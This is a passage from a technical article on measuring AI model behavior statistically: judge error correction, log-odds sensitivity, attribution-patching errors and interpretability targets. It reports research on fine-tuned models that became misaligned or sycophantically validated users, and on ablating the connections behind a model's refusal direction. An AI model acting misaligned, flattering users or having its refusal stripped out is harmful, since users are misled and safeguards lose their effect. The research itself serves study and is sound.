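Huber's model exactly describes a provider that sends a small share of requests to a different model. It fits mislabeled prompts less well, because they contaminate the list of prompts instead of the responses. Suppose a test has 100 prompts labeled harmful. The logit difference between refusing and complying is 2 on 99 of them, and the last is a harmless request with a difference of −20. That one prompt lowers the average logit difference from 2 to 1.78 and the average probability of refusing (if these are the only two tokens) from 0.881 to 0.872. One prompt in 100 can never change the average probability by more than 0.01, but it can change the average logit difference by any amount.

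Judge errors can also push a measure in one direction. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) found that typos and informal spelling led judge models to report social bias in text where they had otherwise reported none. Collecting more samples doesn't remove this kind of error. The paper acknowledges that the noise may instead have exposed bias the judges had overlooked.

Log odds can be sensitive to mixing in a small fraction of unusual outputs, but they are much less sensitive to small changes in the logits, which is often how small changes to a model act. If each logit changes by at most 0.1, the difference between two logits changes by at most 0.2, however rare the tokens are. The probability of a token then changes by at most about 0.00002 if it starts at 0.0001, and by at most about 0.05 if it starts at 0.5.

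For example, *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies rounding errors in reinforcement learning systems that use one program to generate responses and another to compute gradients. Both programs use the same model parameters but add numbers in different orders and with different precision, so their logits differ slightly. If no logit differs by more than a small amount $\eta$, the log-probability of a token with probability $p$ differs by at most about $2\eta(1-p)$, which is close to zero for a very likely token and close to $2\eta$ for a rare one.

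These errors add up over a long response and can make training unstable. Li and colleagues therefore left out tokens less than about two millionths as likely as the most likely token. Their bound assumes that the logit errors are small, which may not always be true. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the differences between two such programs and found that very large ones were more common than a normal distribution would predict, a heavy tail that carried over to the log odds.

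### Is sensitivity a fault or an early warning?

Sensitivity is useful because a model's log-probabilities can reveal a change before it appears in sampled responses. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses this to check whether companies alter the models they serve. The method sends the one-letter prompt "x" several times and records the log-probabilities of the most likely first tokens. It then averages these for each token and compares the averages with those from an earlier period.

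The log-probability method distinguished 290 slightly altered versions of five open models from the originals with an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test of accuracy on algebra questions and 0.670 for a comparison of sampled text. The confidence intervals for the first two overlap. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with log-probabilities, $332 with algebra questions and $146 with sampled text. When some of a model's weights were deleted, log-probabilities reliably revealed the loss of 0.1% of them. The accuracy test reliably detected the change only when about 6% were deleted, and the sampled-text comparison only when half were.

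Differences in log-probability can also help researchers find rare failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) covers failures that fine-tuning has made less common. It subtracts the fine-tuned model's log-probabilities from the original model's and adds a multiple of the difference to the original's, which should make the failure more frequent. For example, suppose fine-tuning reduces the probability of a harmful opening from 0.1% to 0.01%. In 1,000 responses, we would expect to see it once before fine-tuning and probably not at all afterward. Its log odds fall by 2.3, and adding twice that to the original model's log odds raises the probability to 9%, assuming the other tokens keep their relative probabilities. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which *Diff Mining* (2026) cites, has a section on this technique.

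A drawback of sensitive measures is that many of the changes they detect don't matter. Chauvin and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's log-probabilities varied between identical requests, partly because a server processes each request together with others. To avoid false alarms, they reported a change only when their measure was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes among 189 services from ten providers. No provider confirmed any of them, and the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. In one case, the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, probably because of a superficial change in how the system splits text into tokens.

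This kind of monitoring would also miss the change in the *Sure* example. Services that provide log-probabilities return only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, and a token with a probability of 0.0001 is often not among them.

Log odds are better for noticing a change than for judging its importance. They rise by about 2.3 when the probability of a harmful response goes from 0.01% to 0.1%, and also when it goes from one in a trillion to one in 100 billion. Over a million uses, the first change raises the expected number of harmful responses from 100 to 1,000, while the second will almost certainly still leave none. A researcher can use log odds to decide where to look, then estimate an expected score to find out how often the behavior occurs.

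### Correcting for a judge's errors

If a judge mislabels at most 1% of responses, the measured rate of a behavior is off by at most 1 percentage point. That error is small if the behavior occurs in half of all responses but large if it occurs in 0.1% of them, where false positives could raise the measured rate to 1.1%.

When a judge's error rates are known, a researcher can remove their effect on an average. Let $\theta$ be the true refusal rate. The judge recognizes a share $q_1$ of refusals (its sensitivity) and a share $q_0$ of other responses (its specificity). Its refusal labels go to the refusals it recognizes, a share $q_1\theta$ of all responses, and to the other responses it gets wrong, a share $(1-q_0)(1-\theta)$. Together, the expected share of responses with that label is

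$$p = (1-q_0) + J\theta$$

where $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$ is a measure of the judge's quality.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of $q_0 = 0.7$ and $q_1 = 0.9$. Then $p = 0.6\theta + 0.3$, so a true rate of 20% looks like 42%, and a true rate of 90% looks like 84%. Solving for $\theta$ gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

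$$\theta = \frac{p - (1-q_0)}{J}$$

Here the correction turns 42% back into 20%. The formula is linear in $p$, so putting in the observed share gives an unbiased estimate of $\theta$. The correction replaces the judge's labels of 1 and 0 with scores of 1.17 and −0.5, so the result is still an expected score. These scores are $1/J$ apart, so further contamination can move the result by up to $\varepsilon/J$. Lee and colleagues extend the method to several categories by inverting a table of how often the judge mistakes each category for each of the others.

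*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to compare criticisms by human and AI reviewers of scientific papers. The judge that decided whether two criticisms were the same had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. At those rates, the formula reduces a raw share of 5% to 2% but leaves a raw share of 20% almost unchanged.

In practice, researchers have to estimate the error rates from responses that people have labeled. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on pairs of responses that users had compared. None was accurate enough for its corrected estimate to be more precise than averaging the same number of human labels. Human labels can also be wrong, but according to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a researcher can correct for known human error rates if human and judge errors are independent given the true label.

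The formula also fails when the judge misses every defect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that reported no defects in a batch of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23. With $p = 0$, the formula gives zero or a negative number, whatever the judge's sensitivity.

A judge may also make different errors on different models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions, which Gemma answered correctly 4.8 percentage points more often. One judge's raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma ($J = 0.09$) than Qwen ($J = 0.38$). A different method, which used separate human labels for each model and relied less on a weak judge, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated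 the gap, at 13 to 15 points with the two judges Fiedler tried.

Fiedler's analysis doesn't cover nonlinear measures in general, but researchers can estimate some of them from corrected averages. For example, they can estimate the caving rate by correcting its numerator and denominator and then dividing. The estimate is biased, but it approaches the true value as the samples grow.

Other nonlinear measures depend on which responses the judge's errors affect, as well as on its overall error rates. Suppose a model always answers *No*, and a judge misreads 30% of its answers as *Yes*. If the errors are independent, two answers to the same question appear to conflict 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). If the judge misreads both answers on 30% of the questions and neither on the rest, they never appear to conflict. The error rate and the average label are the same in both cases, so no formula that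 uses only those two numbers can give the right contradiction rate in general.

The worst case over prompts has the same problem. Suppose a model never fails on any of 100 prompts, and a judge that detects every real failure also wrongly flags 1% of responses. The corrected average failure rate is zero, which is right. If the false flags are spread evenly, each prompt has a measured rate of 1%, and the formula corrects the maximum to zero as well. If they all fall on one prompt, that prompt has a measured rate of 100%, which the formula leaves unchanged. To correct the maximum, a researcher would need the judge's error rates on each prompt, which could require human labels for every prompt.

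## How wrong is a linear approximation to a nonlinear behavior?

The influence function gives the slope of a behavior measure for very small changes in a model's output distribution. Steering or retraining a model usually causes larger changes, so using the slope to predict their effect introduces a linearization error, the gap between the true and predicted effects. For some nonlinear measures, this error is small or easy to correct. For others, the slope doesn't exist, or is zero even though the true effect is large.

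### The von Mises expansion

Suppose an intervention changes a model's output distribution from $P$ to $Q$. We can move between them gradually by using the mixture $(1-t)P + tQ$ and raising $t$ from 0 to 1. A functional $T$ then becomes an ordinary function of $t$, and its slope at the start is the average influence of the responses that $Q$ produces. Extending that slope to $t = 1$ gives

$$T(Q) = T(P) + \sum_y Q(y)\,\mathrm{IF}(y) + R$$

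This is the first-order von Mises expansion, which dates from the 1940s. The remainder $R$ is the linearization error.

A linear approximation to an expected score has no remainder. A polynomial functional of degree $k$ is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $k$, so its expansion is exact once it includes the terms up to order $k$. *Smoothing Effects of Bagging* (2016) gives the terms of every order and notes that, for functionals in general, the full series may not exist.

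If the slope changes smoothly along the path, $R$ is of second order, so going a tenth of the way from $P$ to $Q$ reduces the linear term to a tenth and $R$ to about a hundredth. Linear approximations therefore work well for sampling error. Suppose a model answers *Yes* with probability $p = 0.7$, so two of its answers differ with probability $2p(1-p) = 0.42$. With 100 responses, an estimate of $p$ is typically off by 0.046, which gives a linear term of 0.037 and a remainder of 0.004 in absolute value. With 10,000 responses, the two terms fall to 0.0037 and 0.00004.

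*Nonparametric Robust Comparison of Solutions under Input Uncertainty* (Gonzalez-Hodar, Milz and Song, 2025) gives a general result of this kind for simulations whose output depends on a fixed number of independent draws. The average output has the same form as a polynomial functional. Across all the distributions that remain plausible after $n$ observations, the largest linearization error shrinks like $1/n$, while sampling error shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{n}$. But for an intervention, the distance between $P$ and $Q$ is fixed, so collecting more responses doesn't reduce the linearization error.

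The remainder isn't always of second order. *Nonparametric Estimation of Renyi Divergence and Friends* (2014) proves a second-order remainder for a family of measures that compare two distributions, but assumes that their densities stay above some positive minimum. Without such a minimum, the slope can be infinite, as it is for the entropy of a model that always answers *No*. Moving 1% of the probability to *Yes* raises the entropy by 5.6 times the amount moved, and this ratio rises to 7.9 for 0.1% and 10.2 for 0.01%, growing without limit as the change shrinks. The log odds of a rare token have a finite slope, but the linear approximation is useful only for changes much smaller than the token's probability.

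### When two answers change together

The contradiction rate for honesty is $b + s - 2bs$, where $b$ is the probability that a model affirms a claim when asked neutrally and $s$ is the probability that it does so under pressure. If both are 0.95, the rate is 0.095, and its slope is $1 - 2b = -0.9$ with respect to $s$ and $1 - 2s = -0.9$ with respect to $b$.

If an intervention lowers $s$ to 0.15 and leaves $b$ alone, the slope predicts a rise of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, to 0.815. That is exactly right. If the intervention also lowers $b$ to 0.75, the slopes predict a further rise of 0.18, to 0.995, but the true rate is 0.675. The gap is the product term that the linear approximation leaves out:

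$$-2\,\Delta b\,\Delta s = -2 \times (-0.2) \times (-0.8) = -0.32$$

The linear approximation also gets the direction of $b$'s effect wrong once the model mostly denies the claim under pressure. Lowering $b$ makes more of the neutral answers denials, which creates contradictions when the model mostly affirms the claim under pressure but removes them when it mostly denies it. At $s = 0.15$, lowering $b$ by 0.2 reduces the contradiction rate by 0.14. An attribution method based on the original slopes would instead attribute a 0.18 increase in the rate to the component that lowered $b$.

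A remainder made only of products is convenient because it vanishes when one factor in each product is zero. Medical statisticians also rely on this property, for example in *Efficient transport and generalization of survival treatment effects* (2026). The remainder there contains only products of estimation errors, so it vanishes if one quantity in each product is estimated correctly.

The contradiction rate for a repeated question doesn't have this advantage, because $s$ always equals $b$ and the product becomes $-2(\Delta b)^2$. If $b$ falls from 0.95 to 0.15, the linear prediction is 1.535, which is impossible for a rate, and the true value is 0.255.

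### Kinks

Dual-stance tests measure sycophancy as the minimum of two agreement rates. This minimum has slope 1 in the lower rate and 0 in the higher one, but it has a kink where the rates are equal, so it has no derivative there. If both rates are 0.9, raising one to 1 doesn't change the minimum, but lowering one to 0.8 lowers it by 0.1. A model that agrees equally with both sides, the clearest case of sycophancy, is at the kink.

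Effects at a kink are also not additive. Suppose removing one component lowers the first rate from 0.9 to 0.8, and removing another lowers the second rate from 0.9 to 0.8. Each removal alone lowers the minimum by 0.1, but removing both also lowers it by 0.1 rather than 0.2. Halving the changes would halve this discrepancy, so a linear approximation has the same relative error for small changes as for large ones.

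*Valuing Winners* (2026) derives the same property for the larger of two average outcomes in an experiment. The derivative is linear unless the averages are tied. At a tie, every direction of change has its own slope, but these slopes don't combine linearly.

Kinks also affect error bars. Researchers often calculate these with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the responses already collected and recomputes the measure each time. *Empirical Likelihood for Nonsmooth Functionals* (2026) explains that when several options tie for the maximum, the ordinary bootstrap in effect replaces the kink with a straight line. The resulting confidence intervals contain the true value less often than they should. More resampling won't help, because the kink causes the failure, as *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions* (2014) shows more generally.

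### Flat points

A linear approximation can also fail when the slope exists but is zero. The squared shift in a model's answers under pressure, $(b - s)^2$, reaches its minimum of zero when pressure has no effect, so its slope there is also zero. Suppose $b = s = 0.9$, and removing one component would lower $s$ to 0.6 while removing another would do nothing. Removing the first would raise the squared shift from 0 to 0.09, but a gradient gives both components a score of zero. It therefore can't identify which parts of an honest model keep it honest under pressure.

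Dorigo (2026), in *Localizing Global Discrepancies*, studied this problem for measures of how far a dataset departs from a reference distribution, to find which observations cause the departure. For many squared measures, the first-order influence of every observation, even an extreme outlier, is zero when the two distributions match, so it gives no basis for ranking single observations. Any remaining information is in pairs or larger groups of observations.

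Squaring also makes small departures hard to see. One of Dorigo's examples is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar observations are within and between two distributions. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data comes from a new source, this measure is $\varepsilon^2$ times what it would be if all the data came from that source. With 1% of the data from the new source, the measure is only 0.01% of that value.

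### Plateaus

Attribution methods need slopes with respect to a model's internal activations, which adds a second source of error. A probability is linear in the output distribution, so its von Mises remainder is zero, but it is nonlinear in the logits. If the log odds of refusing rise by a small amount, the probability $p$ of refusing rises by $p(1-p)$ times that amount. The slope $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$, 0.01 at $p = 0.99$ and 0.001 at $p = 0.999$. Near 0 and 1 the curve is almost flat, a problem known as saturation.

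Suppose a model's log odds of refusing would be −4 without two particular components. Each component adds 5, which raises the log odds to 6, so the model refuses 99.75% of the time. The slope of the refusal probability with respect to the log odds is only 0.0025 there, so a gradient predicts that removing one component would lower the refusal rate by about 1 percentage point. The rate would actually fall by 27 points. Removing both would lower it by 98 points, while the gradient predicts about 2. The components seem unimportant by their gradients because together they push the refusal rate close to its maximum, where the slope is small.

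### Slopes along a path and second-order terms

Integrated gradients avoids relying on the slope at a single point. It moves the activations in a straight line from their original values $a$ to their new values $a'$ and averages the slope along the way. The contribution of activation $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (a'_i - a_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}\big(a + t(a'-a)\big)\,dt$$

These contributions add up exactly to the total change $F(a') - F(a)$, a property called completeness. By the chain rule, the terms under the integrals sum to the slope of $F$ along the path, and integrating that slope gives the total change. In the refusal example, each of the two components gets half of the 98 points. Measuring the slope at the middle of each of ten equal steps gives a total within 0.1 points of the true one.

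Completeness guarantees that the contributions sum to the total change, but the individual contributions may not be meaningful. In the contradiction example, the same method splits the total rise of 0.58 into 0.56 for $s$ and 0.02 for $b$. The 0.02 is the average of +0.18, the effect of changing $b$ first, and −0.14, the effect of changing it last. A reader who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that $b$ hardly matters.

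Another remedy keeps the starting point and adds the second-order term of the Taylor expansion:

$$\Delta F \approx \nabla F \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in the activations, and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the target with respect to them. Computing all of $H$ would take a great deal of compute, but the formula needs only the product $H\delta$, which takes one additional backward pass. The next table compares the two remedies on the examples above.

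| Example | True change | Slope only | With second-order term | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction rate, when $b$ falls from 0.95 to 0.75 and $s$ from 0.95 to 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Minimum of two agreement rates, when one stays at 0.90 and the other falls from 0.92 to 0.82 | −0.08 | 0 | 0 | −0.08 |
| Squared shift, when $b$ stays at 0.9 and $s$ falls from 0.9 to 0.6 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
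| Refusal rate, when both components are removed | −0.98 | −0.02 | −0.15 | −0.98 |

Adding the second-order term makes the approximation exact for the two quadratic measures. It doesn't help at the kink, because the minimum is linear on either side. It also recovers little of the change on the plateau, where the curvature at the starting point is close to zero too. Integrated gradients gets all four totals right, but it fails if the whole path runs along a kink. For example, if both agreement rates fall together from 0.9 to 0.8, they are tied at every point, so the minimum has no gradient to average.

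### Errors in attribution patching

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured these errors in language models. They compared attribution patching, which estimates the effect of replacing an activation from a gradient, with the true effect in 14 combinations of model and task. Their error measure covers the five components with the largest true effects and is a percentage of the range of true effects. With the slope alone, it ran from 7.4% to 68.7%. Five of the combinations show how much the remedies varied:

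| Model and task | Slope only | One second-order step | Five second-order steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing the right name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia 410M, choosing the right name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Pythia 410M, recalling facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, choosing the right name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too expensive |
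| Gemma 2 9B, recalling facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | too expensive |

In the second row, a single second-order step doubled the error because the patch was too large for the expansion to be accurate. Dividing the patch into five smaller steps and correcting each one fixed this, but it required ten backward passes per component instead of one. On the two larger models, integrated gradients would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task.

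None of the remedies reduced the error much on factual recall. With enough points, integrated gradients would give the exact effect of patching a single component, so either ten points were too few or part of the error has another cause.

The target in these tests was the log-probability of the correct token, which isn't logit-linear, and this may account for some of the error. The layers between the component and the output also matter. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based only on the component's own curvature had an error of more than 750%.

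Errors of this size can change which components a researcher investigates. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect on choosing the right name, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. The second-order correction moved it up to 12th. To find such cases without running the patch, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate. In Pythia 410M, flagging components with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But this flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large.

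Attribution patching can also work in one model and fail in a similar one. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared it with activation patching in two models that control robots. The correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.95 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.09 in π0.5.

### Measuring some effects directly

Activation patching has no linearization error, but it needs a separate run for every component and prompt. Researchers can save time by estimating all the effects and checking only the largest, but the number of checks needed varies widely. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) tested this on layers of Gemma 2 9B with 14,336 neurons each, using a logit difference as the target. To reduce the total error to 1% of the total effect, the researchers had to check 32 neurons per layer for subject-verb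 agreement, 2,416 for choosing the right name and 5,664 for recalling facts. The target was logit-linear in all three tasks, so the differences come from the path through the network.

Their own method uses some of its measurements to check a representative sample of neurons. On a given prompt, many of the estimates are wrong in the same direction, so they add the sample's median error to every estimate they haven't checked. With 256 measurements per layer, this reduced the error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. When they instead used the median error of the largest estimates, which aren't a representative sample, the error nearly doubled on two of the three tasks.

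Reusing corrections from earlier prompts can help more, but it is riskier. For average effects on recalling facts, it cut the error by 75–79% in two models without any new measurements. For choosing the right name in Qwen 2.5 7B, it raised the error by 52%, probably because the earlier measurements had favored attention heads with large estimates. (These tests covered attention heads instead of neurons.)

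Even exact measurements of single components don't show how components act together. In the refusal example, removing either component alone lowers the refusal rate by 27 points. Adding the two effects gives 54 points, but removing both components lowers the rate by 98. Testing every pair of neurons in one of the Gemma layers would take about 100 million runs per prompt.

Some measures can be approximated to a guaranteed accuracy with less computation. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate how an output would change if each token of the prompt were deleted in turn. They note that a linear approximation can underestimate the effect of a deletion, because deleting a token is a large change. Their algorithm estimates the higher-order terms of the Taylor expansion from slopes in random directions. For an error of about $\varepsilon$,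 it needs on the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ evaluations of the model, however long the prompt is. The guarantee requires the terms of the expansion to shrink quickly as their order rises, an assumption that Liaw and colleagues checked on Llama 3.2 1B.

### Errors in training-data influence

Estimates of training-data influence have a similar problem. Removing examples changes the curvature of the training loss, but ordinary influence functions still use the original curvature.

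Suppose the "model" is the average of ten numbers, five 1s and five 0s. The average is 0.5, and without the 1s it is 0. An influence function estimates that removing each 1 lowers the average by 0.5/10 = 0.05, so removing all five should lower it to 0.25. The estimated change is half the true change because the influence function still divides by ten when only five numbers are left. A Newton step, which uses the curvature of the remaining data, divides by five and gets the right answer.

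In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) observed the same kind of underestimate in logistic regression models that classified images, sounds and emails. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data and compared the estimated effect with the actual effect after retraining. Influence functions usually underestimated the effect, especially when there were few examples relative to the number of parameters. A Newton step was much more accurate, but it needs a new matrix inversion for every set of removed examples.

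Their compromise, the rescaled influence function, takes a separate Newton step for each example and adds up the results. In logistic regression, this only requires dividing each example's influence by $1 - h$, where $h$ is its leverage, a measure of how much of the curvature depends on that example. This doubles the estimate at $h = 0.5$ and hardly changes it at $h = 0.01$. The rescaled estimates nearly matched the Newton step in these tests, but they don't account for how removing one example changes the effect of removing another. In the average of ten numbers, they would therefore predict a fall of 0.28 instead of 0.5.

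How fast do these errors grow? For logistic regression on random data, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, worked this out up to logarithmic factors. Let $n$ be the number of examples, $d$ the number of parameters and $k$ the number of examples removed at random. When $d$ is much larger than $k$, the typical errors in the estimated parameters are

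$$\text{Newton step: } \frac{kd}{n^2} \qquad\qquad \text{influence function: } \frac{k^{1/2} d^{3/2}}{n^2}$$

The influence function's error is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{d/k}$, or 10 for removing $k = 1$ example from a model with $d = 100$ parameters. Removing the examples moves the parameters by roughly $\sqrt{kd}/n$, so the influence function's relative error is about $d/n$. The proof requires $d$ and $k$ to be much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$, which excludes language models.

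Other methods trace the effect of removing an example through each later training step. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested such estimates by repeating training without the example at one step. Much of the error came from assuming a simpler training algorithm than the one used. After they corrected this, most of the remaining error came from linearizing each step. A higher learning rate makes each step larger, and the errors accumulate over the rest of training. In Llama 3.2 1B, the rank correlation between estimated and true influence was 0.67 at the lowest learning rate they tried and 0.28 at a rate 12 times as high. For GPT-2, a tenfold increase lowered the correlation only from 0.84 to 0.73.

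Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that uses the original training run to estimate the linearization error for each example. The rank correlation between the estimated and true errors was between 0.83 and 0.89, so a researcher can tell, without retraining the model, which influence estimates are least reliable.

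## How can a nonlinear behavior be made to fit a linear method?

Many interpretability methods can't use a judge's verdict directly, because the verdict isn't a weighted sum of logits and, for a given text, doesn't change with the model's internal computation. Researchers therefore use a substitute target, which can leave out part of the behavior they want to explain.

| Workaround | Substitute target | What it gains | What it can miss |
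|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast sampled responses | log-probabilities of the responses, weighted by their scores | works with any judge | behavior that never appears in the sample, and the effect of large changes |
| Explain an internal direction | the model's internal state measured along that direction | exactly linear at that layer | causes of the behavior that bypass the direction |
| Make one token carry the behavior | difference between two logits | exactly logit-linear | what the model does without the added token or format |

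### Contrasting sampled responses

Changing an activation $a$ inside a model doesn't change the score $s(y)$ of a given response, only the probability $P(y)$ that the model produces it. The gradient of the expected score is therefore

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a}\sum_y P(y)\,s(y) = \sum_y s(y)\,\frac{\partial P(y)}{\partial a} = \sum_y P(y)\,s(y)\,\frac{\partial \log P(y)}{\partial a}$$

The last step holds because the derivative of $\log P$ is the derivative of $P$ divided by $P$. The gradient of an expected score is therefore the average, over the model's responses, of each response's score times the gradient of its log-probability. A researcher can estimate this average by sampling responses, having a judge score them, and computing the gradients of their log-probabilities. Reinforcement learning uses the same identity, called the policy gradient, to train models. *From Outcome to Representation*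 (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derived it for activations.

Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change the gradient, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and their derivatives therefore add up to zero. If we subtract the average score $\bar s$, the result is the gradient of a weighted sum of log-probabilities:

$$\sum_y w(y)\log P(y), \qquad w(y) = P(y)\,\big(s(y) - \bar s\big)$$

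with the weights frozen at their current values. In the three-token model from earlier, *No* scores 1, *Maybe* 0.5 and *Yes* 0, and the average is 0.71. The weights are 0.19, −0.02 and −0.17. They sum to zero, so we can replace the log-probabilities with logits. Raising the logit of *No* by 0.1 should then raise the expected score by 0.019, which is correct. Raising it by 3 should raise the score by 0.58, but the true rise is 0.27. The identity gives the exact slope of a judged behavior, and large changes still produce a linearization error.

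For longer responses, the normalizing terms cancel only at the first token, because later tokens follow different contexts. Methods that need only a gradient can use the log-probabilities as they are. A method that needs a weighted sum of logits, such as an attribution graph, can treat each position separately. The slope of a token's log-probability is $1-p$ with respect to its own logit and $-p_i$ with respect to every other logit, where $p$ is the token's probability and $p_i$ is the probability of the other token. Fixing these slopes at their current values gives the weights, which sum to zero.

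Li and colleagues used the identity with integrated gradients to find which parts of small models matter for solving math problems. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, setting the top-ranked features to zero lowered accuracy from 63% to 29%, while doing the same to random features lowered it to 60%. They also switched off groups of neurons directly to see which mattered most, and compared those neurons with their top-ranked 5%. The overlap was 30%, against 9% for ordinary integrated gradients and 6% for a random choice. The outcome-based target was clearly better, but it still missed most of the neurons the direct test identified.

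*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of gradient repeatedly to train a ranking of a model's parts. With a judge's scores as the training signal, the method traced refusal to a small share of the weight changes that had turned a base model into a chat model. The first training step is equivalent to a form of integrated gradients, but later steps can correct its errors.

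If every response to a prompt gets the same score, all the weights are zero, so Arora and colleagues leave such prompts out. Researchers therefore can't use this target to explain why a model always refuses a certain request, unless they sample enough responses to find an exception.

When scores are 0 or 1, the identity becomes a comparison between two groups of responses. Let $p$ be the rate of the behavior on one prompt, $g_1$ the average gradient of $\log P(y)$ over responses that show it, and $g_0$ the average over the others. Since $p\,g_1 + (1-p)\,g_0 = 0$,

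$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial a} = p\,g_1 = p(1-p)\,(g_1 - g_0)$$

Dividing by $p(1-p)$ turns the left side into the gradient of the log odds of the behavior. So the contrast $g_1 - g_0$ shows how an activation affects the log odds that the judge will find the behavior in a complete response. Averaging this contrast over prompts weights them equally, as with a logit difference, while averaging effects on the rate gives more weight to prompts where $p$ is near 1/2.

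OpenAI researchers used a contrast of this kind to look for the causes of misaligned responses. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, worked with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal state into a large number of features called latents. For each prompt, they sampled one completion $C$ with the behavior and one completion $C'$ without it. If a latent has direction $d$, its score is

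$$\big((a - \bar a)\cdot d\big)\;\big(\nabla_a\,[\log P(C) - \log P(C')]\cdot d\big)$$

where $a$ is the state at one token of the prompt and $\bar a$ is the average state over many prompts. The first factor measures how much more active the latent is than usual, and the second how strongly it favors $C$ over $C'$. The researchers averaged this score over the prompt's tokens and over all pairs.

They tried it on two models. They took 35 pairs of completions from the first, which had learned to give inaccurate health information and had also become misaligned in other areas, and 148 pairs from the second, which sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't. For each model, they selected the 100 highest-scoring latents from about two million, steered with each one in turn, and had GPT-5 grade the new responses.

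The comparison set was the 100 latents whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one. In both cases, more of the latents chosen by attribution changed the behavior, and their average effect was larger. This is expected, because a latent's activity can differ between two models for reasons unrelated to the behavior. Attribution also requires only one model.

The same latent ranked first in both cases. Steering toward it produced a 53% increase in misalignment and a 40% increase in undesirable validation, the largest effects of any latent tested. It is most active on political argument and emotionally charged commentary, and steering toward it makes responses provocative and aggressive. Dupre la Tour and Mossing found the overlap surprising. It may occur because a contrast picks up anything that tends to differ between the two groups of responses, including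 their tone. The steering test shows that the latent affects the grades, but the grades may also partly reflect tone.

The scores also cover only the latents' activity in the prompt, so they miss latents that act while the model writes its response. Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend using completions the model itself produced. The identity above also requires this, because its average is over the model's own distribution.

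### Explaining an internal direction

A researcher can also explain the coordinate $v \cdot h$ instead of the output, where $h$ is the model's internal state at some layer and $v$ is a direction in it. This coordinate is exactly linear in $h$. Because $h$ is a sum of earlier components' outputs, the coordinate splits into one term per component, as a logit does.

The same arithmetic can explain the scores of reward models, which rate responses to help train other models. A reward model typically computes its score as the dot product of its final state with a fixed vector. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, splits that score exactly among the reward model's components. This split explains why the reward model gave the score, but not why the other model wrote the response.

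A direction explains a behavior only to the extent that the behavior passes through it. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) tested this for refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their refusal direction was the model's average layer-15 state on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones. They ranked the connections between the model's components by their contribution to the state's coordinate along this direction, then switched off the top 3,000. On 64 new harmful prompts, the refusal metric (the log odds of opening with a refusal token) fell from 4.94 to −9.73. Switching off random sets of connections left it above 4.5.

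Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu then restored the coordinate to its normal value and left the rest of the state as it was. The metric rose to 4.10, recovering 94.2% of the loss (95% confidence interval: 90.7% to 97.6%). However, they had chosen the damaged connections for their effect on the coordinate, so the damage would be expected to act mostly through it. For this reason, they don't claim that refusal in general depends on a single direction.

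The results for the connections were similar when measured on complete responses. The model refused 94% of the prompts normally and 20% with the 3,000 connections switched off. When only those connections kept their normal values, it refused 95%.

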